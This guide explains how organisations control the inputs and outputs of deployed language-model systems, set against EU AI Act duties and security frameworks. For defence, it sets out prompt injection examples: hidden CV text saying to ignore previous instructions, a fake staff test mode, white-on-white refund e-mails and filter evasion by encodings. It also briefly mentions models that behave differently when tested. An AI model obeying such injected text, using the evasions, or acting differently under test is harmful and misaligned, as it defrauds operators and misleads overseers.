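# Input and output controls for deployed AI systems: what the frameworks require, how guardrails meet them, and how they are audited

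## What is controlled, and what counts as a framework

Input and output controls are the measures an organisation uses to check the text, files and data that go into a deployed artificial intelligence model, check what comes out, and limit what the surrounding software may do as a result. They matter especially for large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, because companies now connect these models to mailboxes, databases and payment systems. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and vendors have published documents about which controls to have. Some of these are law and others are only advice, and their wording ranges from broad aims to single statements that a tester can mark as passed or failed.

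Controls need to cover the whole *deployed AI system*, which is a model in real use together with the software, data sources, tools and people around it. *Input* means anything the software places in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its answer. This includes users' messages, the operator's instructions, retrieved documents, files and tool results. *Output* means anything the model produces, including structured data, code and requests to use a tool.

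### One message through the system

An invented retailer, used here as an example, has a customer-service assistant that answers from help pages, reads customers' e-mails and can issue refunds. The assistant handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. All figures about the retailer are made up. A customer types that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Ordinary software now assembles the context. It begins with the system instructions, which the retailer's staff wrote in advance and which tell the model to be polite, discuss only orders and give refunds only within 30 days. It searches the help pages and adds the text of the one on damaged goods. Then it adds the customer's message and an e-mail the customer sent yesterday. The model processes the context and produces a *tool call*, a request for software to do something, in this case look up the order. The software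 runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again and produces a second tool call, for a £39 refund. After the payment software confirms the refund, the model produces a reply to the customer.

When an AI system makes a payment, the model only outputs a request as text in an agreed format, and a separate program either carries it out or does not. Much of the system's security depends on this separation between request and execution.

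| Point in the path | Who could have written what passes here | What a check can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | Anyone who can open the chat window | Abuse, card numbers, attempts to redirect the model |
| The system instructions load | The retailer's staff | A change that nobody approved |
| A help page or e-mail enters the context | Staff for the help page, any outsider for the e-mail | Hidden text, instructions addressed to the model |
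| A tool call leaves the model | The model, influenced by everything above | Whether the order belongs to this customer and the sum is within the limit |
| A tool result comes back | The order database, including fields that customers filled in | Unexpected fields, text that reads like an instruction |
| The reply leaves for the customer | The model | Other customers' data, promises the retailer will not keep |

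*Untrusted content*, the middle column, is content that an outsider could have written or altered, and the system must give it no authority. The e-mail plainly qualifies. Designers easily overlook the order record, which also qualifies if it has a "note to the driver" box that customers fill in. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers to clean tool responses before they enter the context and to check data as early as possible, for instance when the software retrieves it.

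Some classifications are coarser. MBSD's *プロンプトインジェクションの対策* (2025), a slide deck from a Japanese security firm on prompt injection countermeasures, sorts the measures for a chatbot into those applied to the input, inside the model and to the output. For an assistant that can pay out money, it makes sense to split the output controls into those for text and those for payments, since errors in each need different checks.

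### Prompt injection

Several of those checks exist because of *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022.

In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. Someone might tell the retailer's assistant that it is now in staff test mode and should refund the last five orders. OWASP likens this to social engineering and uses "jailbreak" only for attempts to defeat the model supplier's safety training. The attacker normally also receives the result.

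In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come in content other than the user's prompt, and the attacker may never use the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. An attacker could do the same to the retailer by e-mailing a request for a refund on every open order, written in white text on a white background so that a clerk would not notice it. If the attacker altered a help page instead, the instructions would enter the model's context whenever a customer's question retrieved that page. Images and audio can also contain instructions.

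OWASP considers indirect prompt injection typically the dominant threat to systems that retrieve outside content and use tools. How much harm it has done so far is less clear. OWASP (2026) says its latest list of the ten leading risks for language-model applications is grounded in thousands of real security incidents. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running even though relatively few recorded incidents involved it. The ranking is therefore best read as a judgement about exposure by people who build and defend these systems, rather than a count of losses.

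### Why ordinary input validation does not carry over

Web developers met a similar-looking problem decades ago and largely solved it. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by pasting whatever the customer typed into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '...'`

In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the e-mail box. The quotation mark closes the value early, and the rest becomes part of the SQL command. Since one always equals one, the database returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank in it and the value separately. The database parses the command before it handles the value, so it can only compare whatever the attacker types with e-mail addresses.

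A language model has no such blank. Inside the model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The paper's example is a software agent prompted to inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it. The report is d, and nothing prevents the person who files it from including instructions.

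Developers can put markers around the data and instruct the model to ignore any commands between them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are still text in the same stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes markers, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

Classical validation also checks format. For example, software may reject any order number that doesn't have eight digits. Such checks are worth keeping, but an e-mail in plain English has no fixed format to check, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that valid inputs may still carry an attacker's instructions. Lists of forbidden phrases do little better. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can keep rephrasing, and OWASP lists some of the methods: encodings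 such as base64, emojis, misspellings, mixed languages, and attacks split into pieces that each look harmless.

Is this a temporary weakness that better training will remove? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that, for a broad class of models, training cannot remove it completely. Their standard is that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool should depend on what untrusted text means and never on how somebody encoded it. Part of the proof concerns a guesser who examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest error rate any guesser can reach is

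P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best guesser is still wrong one time in a hundred. For single words the overlap is certain, because the model turns "please" into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. For the richer representations deeper in the model, which also reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap, and support the assumption with published attacks that work. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour over an unlimited number of encodings.

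The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it allows for a defence that stops nearly all attacks. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover systems in which a program outside the model determines whether a tool may run. The retailer's refund software could be such a program.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that even if instructions were cleanly separated from data, false data could still corrupt a tool call. If a customer falsely writes in an e-mail that the kettle cost £390, the e-mail contains no command to block, but checking the price against the order record catches the error.

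David C therefore compares a language model instead to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that an outsider with few privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model inherently confusable. On this view, the organisation has to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should reconsider using a model at all where it cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

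### Guardrails and their mistakes

A *guardrail* is a check outside the main model that allows, changes, blocks or escalates an input, an output or an action. It can be as simple as a few lines of code that refer any refund above £50 to a member of staff. The system instructions and the model's safety training are not guardrails in this sense, because both act through the model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

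When a check requires a judgement about language, developers often use a *classifier*, a model that scores how well content fits a category. The retailer's classifier scores each incoming e-mail from 0 to 1 for prompt injection. The *threshold* is the score at which the guardrail acts. With a threshold of 0.8, an e-mail that scores 0.85 goes to a human and one that scores 0.75 goes to the model.

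A *false positive* is a harmless item that the guardrail flags, such as a customer's message that reads "Please ignore my previous message, the parcel has turned up" and scores 0.86. A *false negative* is a harmful item that it misses, such as a courteous paragraph in Portuguese that asks the assistant to change the refund account and scores 0.3. OWASP sees a substantial risk of both in detecting prompt injection, and says a detector may need extra training for support tickets, which contain instructions even when they are harmless. If only one message in a thousand is an attack, even a classifier that seldom flags harmless messages may flag more of them than attacks.

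A language model can also be the detector, which helps with attacks that share no wording with earlier ones. It costs more and takes longer, and crafted text may influence the detector as well.

### Five kinds of document

A *framework* is any published set of practices or requirements, from voluntary guidance to a certifiable standard. A *requirement* is a statement, in a framework or a law, of what must or should be true of the system, and a *control* is a measure an organisation uses to meet it. Four kinds of framework are in common use, alongside law.

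- **Risk guidance** helps an organisation find and weigh its risks and leaves the choice of measures open. An example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- **A management-system standard** covers how the organisation runs itself: who is responsible, which policies exist, when somebody reviews them. An example is ISO/IEC 42001.
- **A catalogue of technical controls** lists individual properties that engineers can build and testers can examine. An example is the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard from OWASP.
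- **A certification scheme** adds an assessor, a scoring method and a certificate to show to customers. An example is the scheme of the American company HITRUST.
- **A law** binds the organisations within its scope whether they like it or not. An example is the European Union's AI Act.

These kinds of framework overlap somewhat, since auditors also issue certificates against management-system standards. They differ more clearly in how broad or specific their wording is. Google's *Controls*, a public list of security measures for AI, has a broadly worded entry under risk governance: "Inventory, measure, and monitor residual risk to AI in your organization." Almost any company could claim to do this, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

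Management-system language sets out procedures. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, though part of a control catalogue, uses this language when it requires organisations to "establish, document, approve, communicate, apply, evaluate and maintain" their audit policies. An auditor can ask for the signed policy and check its date. Legal language assigns a duty to a specific party, as in this invented example: "The deployer shall keep a record of every refund the system issues for two years." (The deployer is whoever puts the product to use.) Certification schemes also include instructions for the assessor, such as this line from a HITRUST draft: "Examine policies related to each evaluative element within the requirement statement."

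OWASP's catalogue comes closest to a plain test: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An agent here is a model-driven program that acts through tools, and its credentials are the keys it uses to log in to other systems. The tester compares the schedule with the log of key changes and records a pass or fail. The requirement sets no maximum interval, so rotating keys once every five years would pass if that were the defined schedule.

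A system can meet requirements this precise and still miss an attack, as two requirements about input show. *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, states that organisations must validate untrusted input, including user queries, retrieved data and tool output, before it reaches the model. If validation detects a malicious pattern such as prompt injection, they must block or sanitise the input. A tester can check both requirements in an afternoon. But the second applies only when the check detects something, so the retailer passes even though the Portuguese e-mail that scored 0.3 reaches the model.

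## Finding out which controls the law requires

An organisation can choose its voluntary frameworks, but not its laws, so it makes sense to look up the legal duties first. The procedure is the same in most places:

1. List every country where people use the system or receive its output.
2. Work out which role the organisation has under each country's law.
3. Write down what the system is for, including any features planned for the next year.
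4. Find the risk class that the law gives to that use.
5. For that class, list each duty that concerns inputs, outputs, logs or human oversight, with the date from which it applies.

For a company with European customers, most of the work concerns the European Union's AI Act.

### Working the assistant through the EU test

Suppose the invented retailer is based in Leeds and delivers to Ireland. Being outside the EU does not exempt it. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that the Act also covers providers based elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. A reply that a customer reads in Cork would count as output used in the EU.

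Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than a personal activity. The retailer's developers built the assistant on another company's model and gave it the shop's name, so the retailer is both provider and deployer. If it had rented a finished chatbot under the supplier's brand, it would be only a deployer, and the supplier would have the design duties.

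A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, if that product needs an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that software used solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses.

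Answering questions about orders and refunding kettles fits neither description, so the assistant is not high-risk. It is what the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) call a system posing transparency risks, and the main duties are in Article 50.

A small new feature could change the result. The assistant would have a use listed in Annex III if it began to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, or if a telephone version inferred anger from callers' voices, which is emotion recognition. A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider has to document that assessment before launch, and authorities can ask to see it.

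A company that buys its chatbot should also read the contract. If it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, it becomes the system's provider under Article 25. The original supplier must then provide documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

| Applies from | Duty |
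|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices; measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50: telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on nudification systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

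The high-risk duties therefore do not apply to anyone yet. Even after those dates, a system that was already in service stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is not obvious whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, so a company that relies on the exemption should get legal advice before replacing it.

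The National Law Review warns against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, and the rest of the table supports that warning. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026.

### What the high-risk duties ask of a guardrail

If the retailer added credit assessment, four articles would govern its guardrails from December 2027: *Article 15* on robustness and cybersecurity, *Article 12* on logging, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on deployers. The European Commission publishes their text online.

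**Article 15** comes closest to requiring protection against prompt injection, although it doesn't use the term. High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An e-mail with a hidden instruction to approve its sender for credit would fit this description. An input filter covers prevention and some detection, but the provider also needs a way to notice attacks that got through and a plan for undoing the damage.

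The article requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without setting a minimum, and it leaves providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The wording itself leaves unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A stranger who e-mails an attack plainly does, but a customer with an account, whom the retailer has invited to use the chat window, may not.

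A language model also cannot meet a literal reading of "shall be resilient", because Pant and colleagues proved that training cannot remove the weakness completely. The next sentence of the article makes the duty workable by requiring solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For the retailer, that probably means setting limits in the payment and credit software, outside the model.

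Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It does not require a guardrail to *fail closed*, meaning to block when a check breaks or times out. The provider has to decide whether each check should fail closed, and should be able to explain the decision.

Some systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If they meet that law's essential cybersecurity requirements, they count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that their EU declaration of conformity covers these.

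**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the records must include, among other things, the start and end time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant.

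That decision matters for guardrails because a log of blocked messages alone would omit the polite Portuguese attack, which scored 0.3 and passed the guardrail. To investigate it, the retailer would need the score of every message, the threshold at the time, the version of the classifier and the tool calls that followed. Article 12 does not mention any of these, but a provider probably could not identify risky situations without them.

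**Article 14** requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. If an assistant moves money, a stop button that only closes the chat window would work poorly, since the payment software might still be processing a queue of approved requests.

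The article requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions for police and border work. For other systems, oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The article does not require a person to approve every output, so the provider has to work out which cases a guardrail should escalate.

Escalating a case to a person works only if that person pays attention. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither requirement limits how many cases a clerk may have to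 judge in an hour, though that could easily determine whether the clerk catches anything.

**Article 26** sets out the deployer's duties. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty concerns data quality and has little to do with attacks. The retailer controls its help pages and order records, so it would be responsible for an outdated page on credit terms. It does not write its customers' e-mails, but it chooses to feed them to the model, and the article does not specify whether that counts as control.

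Deployers must also retain the automatically generated logs they control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. At 100,000 messages a day, six months of the assistant's logs would cover about 18 million messages, many containing names, addresses and complaints. Designing the log therefore includes deciding what to mask before storage.

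If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The retailer would need to be able to switch off the credit feature without shutting down the rest of the shop.

### Telling customers and marking text

Article 50 applies to the assistant in its current form. If a system talks directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's questions and answers limit this duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, in which the system itself communicates with a human being. The assistant is such a system. The notice must be clear and come at the start of the first interaction.

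The exception for obvious cases depends on what a reasonably well-informed, observant person would notice, and the Commission wants it read narrowly. Showing a fixed AI disclosure at the top of the chat window is easier than arguing that the exception applies. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should display it, because an injected instruction could make the model leave it out.

The Commission's guidelines go further for AI agents. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with its guidance, agents must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. They must do so at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and validation, so a cautious retailer would repeat the notice when the assistant confirms a refund.

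Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The Commission excludes short sequences of numbers or letters, source code, and output that passes between machines without any human seeing it. The assistant's tool calls therefore need no mark, but its replies to customers generally do.

Text is hard to mark reliably. A label in the file or web page is lost when someone copies the text, and a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, can weaken when an output guardrail rewrites the reply. The retailer should therefore test for the mark in the text that customers receive. The mark does not have to be perfect, because the duty allows for the limitations of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

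Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content, which the Commission and the AI Board (representatives of the member states) have assessed as adequate. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### A ban on an output

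Most of these duties concern how well a system works, but the ban on "nudification", which took effect on 2 December 2026, restricts what it may produce. The ban covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

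A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if producing the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse. A deployer is liable only for using a system to make such material. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a copy of the amended text, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover.

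The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, suggest safeguards such as runtime prompt guardrails, output controls, content classification and filtering, refusal training, abuse detection and a way for people to report material. Providers do not have to use all of them. The safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them.

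The definitions nevertheless imply particular checks. Suppose the retailer adds a tool that shows customers in swimwear, using a photograph they upload.

- **On the input**, the tool should check the request and the photograph together. "Make it see-through" is harmless with a picture of a curtain.
- **On the output**, a classifier should look for exposed intimate parts or sexual activity, and for a realistic, identifiable person. Cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body fall outside the ban on non-consensual material.
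- **Between the two**, software should compare the pictures before and after the edit. The Act does not prohibit edits to existing intimate material, such as a brighter background, that neither increase exposure nor alter the sexual activity shown. A classifier that sees only the result cannot tell these edits from prohibited ones.
- **For children**, a separate check should block the material whatever anybody has consented to.
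- **After release**, staff need to receive reports and correct the safeguard that failed.

A tool meant to produce intimate images with consent also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, who may not be the person uploading the photograph. The swimwear tool could avoid that problem by never producing such images.

This duty is stricter than the FINOS requirement to block whatever validation detects, because the provider must show that the safeguards work. But the Act does not set a failure rate above which safeguards count as unreliable.

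It is uncertain how firmly authorities will enforce the ban. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, published before the ban took effect, described enforcement as the real challenge because national authorities, the AI Office and the Commission have to coordinate. One member of the European Parliament told Tech Policy Press that most providers already had measures in place. The article noted that Grok, the chatbot on X, was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

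### Harmonised standards and codes of practice

Words such as "appropriate" leave a provider unsure whether it has done enough. EU product law normally deals with this through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU publishes the reference to such a standard, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Authorities can still rebut this *presumption of conformity* with evidence, but the provider doesn't have to justify each choice from scratch.

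The standards for the high-risk duties are late. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council cited this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing those duties. They also told the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety law together. Before relying on any standard, a provider should check whether the Official Journal lists it and which articles it covers. A certificate for a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create the presumption of conformity.

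Codes of practice have less legal force than harmonised standards. The Omnibus recitals state that the codes under the Act do not grant a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

One of them, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is for companies that supply general-purpose models, and it binds only those that sign it. As published in July 2025, its safety and security chapter was for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The chapter gave monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safety measure, alongside filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse. It did not give companies like the retailer any filtering duties. The supplier's filters may not help the retailer much with refunds either, since the chapter is about large-scale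 dangers such as help with biological weapons.

### China and the United States

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, are binding on services offered to the public in mainland China, but not on organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Providers are responsible for the content their services generate. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and an algorithm filing. A separate, formally voluntary standard sets the numerical pass marks.

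These duties do not depend on a risk class like the EU's. A shopping assistant offered to the Chinese public would need output checks for prohibited content even if it could not issue refunds.

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the AI Act. Deployers must comply with broader laws, such as the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. That act does not require a retailer to filter a chatbot's replies, but a false promise about refunds can be deceptive whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers the publication of intimate images, a later stage than the EU's ban covers. It makes publishing them without consent a crime, including when AI made them, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

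State laws add further duties. A California law passed in 2018 prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The notice at the top of the retailer's chat window should help prevent this deception. State laws can also change before they take effect. Colorado passed an act on AI in consequential decisions in 2024, then postponed it in 2025. A company with American customers should therefore record, for each state, which version of the law it read and when.

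## Choosing a framework and dividing the duties

A law that requires "appropriate" cybersecurity does not specify what engineers should build. Voluntary frameworks fill part of that gap, but there are more of them than one company could sensibly follow. When choosing, it helps to know who each framework is written for, whether its requirements are specific enough for a system to fail a test against them, and whether anyone issues a certificate for meeting them.

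### Comparing the main frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the broadest. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Its companion, the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), applies these headings to the risks of generative models and suggests actions for each. Neither is a catalogue of controls, and Bregkou (2026) notes in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that both deliberately leave infrastructure security to other NIST publications. ISO/IEC 42001 is for just as broad an audience, but it sets requirements for the management system, and auditors certify organisations against it.

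Bregkou's organisation, the Cloud Security Alliance, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives in 18 domains. They range from the physical security of data centres to the protection of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company earns Level 1 of a scheme called STAR for AI by answering the accompanying 320 questions about itself and posting the answers in the Alliance's public registry. Level 2 requires an outside audit.

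OWASP has two very different documents. Its *AI Exchange* is a free, 383-page guide that has contributed to formal standards, including a draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The guide's *AI Security Overview* reports more than 170 authors and describes the text as constantly changing. The passage on monitoring explains which details to log and how they help staff reconstruct an incident. This helps someone design a log, but it contains nothing a tester could mark as failed. OWASP designed the other document, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), for testers.

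Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes 24 controls, most of them a single sentence long. The FINOS catalogue is for financial institutions, but much of its advice on input and output would also suit other businesses, such as shops.

| Framework | Main audience | Can a system fail against the wording? | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Rarely | None |
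| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | The organisation can, on its policies, roles and reviews | Yes |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Developers, security engineers, auditors | Usually | None from OWASP |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Practitioners, researchers, policymakers | No, it is a guide | None |
| AI Controls Matrix | Five roles, from cloud company to customer | Sometimes; many controls require a policy or a process | STAR for AI Level 2 |
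| Google's SAIF | Companies that make models or use them | Rarely | None |
| FINOS catalogue | Financial institutions | Often | None |

A *crosswalk*, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, can save a company from doing the same work twice. In Bregkou's crosswalk for the AI Controls Matrix, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls (59%), the EU AI Act covers 50 (20%), and the two NIST documents cover 18 (7%).

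These percentages measure how much of the Alliance's matrix each framework covers. The last one means that 7% of the Alliance's controls have a full counterpart at NIST, but a company that implements the whole matrix may well cover far more than 7% of what NIST suggests. Many of the unmatched controls concern matters such as encryption keys and business continuity, so the figure is also a poor guide to what NIST offers on prompt injection. An ISO certificate does not show that the 145 controls behind the 59% figure are working, since a management-system standard can cover a subject without anyone testing the filter. Another limitation is that the Alliance drew up the comparison for its own product.

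For one customer-service assistant, AISVS is the most useful framework for deciding what engineers should build and test, and the AI Controls Matrix is the most useful for dividing duties and deciding what to ask suppliers. The retailer could use the NIST framework to rank its risks, and consider ISO/IEC 42001 if business customers start asking for a certificate. *The first real standard for AI security* (2026), a blog article about a draft of AISVS, likens using the NIST framework to verify engineering controls to using a city zoning map to inspect a building's fire suppression system.

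A company that must comply with several frameworks should look for an existing crosswalk before making its own. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes MOSAIC, a group that brings together several AI security initiatives. When MOSAIC was formed, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participating standards.

### What AISVS 1.0 contains

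OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. Chapters 2 (input validation) and 7 (model behaviour and output) matter most for input and output controls. Chapters 1 (training data), 3 (model lifecycle and change control) and 6 (supply chain) cover the model's origin and upkeep. Chapters 4 and 5 cover infrastructure and access control. Chapter 8 covers memory and vector databases, the stores that software searches for relevant text such as help pages.

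Chapter 9 covers agents and the software that coordinates them. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists some of the chapter's subjects: budgets that limit how much an agent may do, human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, and a kill switch. Chapter 10 covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. The last two chapters cover robustness against attacks, followed by monitoring.

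Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, particularly those that deal with customers, process personal data or make consequential decisions. Level 3 is for systems that skilled attackers are likely to target, such as critical infrastructure. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. The retailer's assistant talks to customers about their orders and pays out money, so a lower level would be hard to justify.

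OWASP also says that AISVS is not a governance framework, does not define a method for assessing risk, and does not recommend products. The preface to the earlier 14-chapter draft also excluded general application security and referred readers to OWASP's older standard for web applications. An assistant could therefore meet every AISVS requirement even if the login page of the same application had an SQL injection flaw.

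For each requirement, a separate research wiki describes the threat, the steps an auditor could take and the maturity of the available tools. This helps when a requirement's text is short, but it may not settle what counts as good enough. *The first real standard for AI security* criticizes the draft's requirement to screen inputs for prompt injection for setting neither a detection rate nor an acceptable false positive rate. A team could pass with a weak classifier, so the retailer has to set its own figures for both.

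The same article objects that only Level 3 of the draft dealt with evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to behave differently when it detects a test. The article argues that if a model behaves well only under test, every result is suspect. This is a serious worry for requirements that a tester checks by prompting the model, but it matters much less for a refund limit in the payment software, which works the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

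### The shrinking draft

Sources give conflicting figures for the size of AISVS. In the listing for a talk in Vienna on 25 June 2026, project leaders Sulin, Memisyazici and colleagues (2026) promised more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. The released version has fewer than half as many requirements. The listing may be out of date, since conference speakers usually write such listings months ahead.

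Some of the cuts are visible in the chapter titles. The draft had a fourteenth chapter on human oversight, which version 1.0 lacks, though human approval and the kill switch appear in the chapter on agents. An even older OWASP draft covered ethics as well as security, and its first chapter was called "Training Data Governance & Bias Management". The first chapter is now called "Training Data Integrity & Traceability". It is harder to tell how many of the other requirements the editors dropped and how many they merged.

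OWASP's description of version 1.0 does not explain the reduction. The most likely reason is that the draft's preface limited the standard to controls that are specific to AI, address a security, privacy or safety risk, and can be checked objectively. Much material on governance, ethics and bias would fail at least one of these tests. But the preface already included the tests when the draft had 14 chapters, so they explain the cuts only if the editors applied them more strictly towards the end.

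Checklists from the first half of 2026 are unsafe to reuse because a requirement copied from the draft may now have a different number or no longer exist. OWASP recommends putting the version in front of each identifier, as in v1.0-C9.4.3. OWASP locks the text of each released version, so a reference in this form will continue to lead to the same sentence.

### NIST's overlays, under a new name

NIST has a detailed catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which predates the current interest in language models. NIST is now preparing *overlays* for AI. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting and modifying controls, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open. For the retailer, an overlay would be a useful middle option between the broad NIST framework and AISVS.

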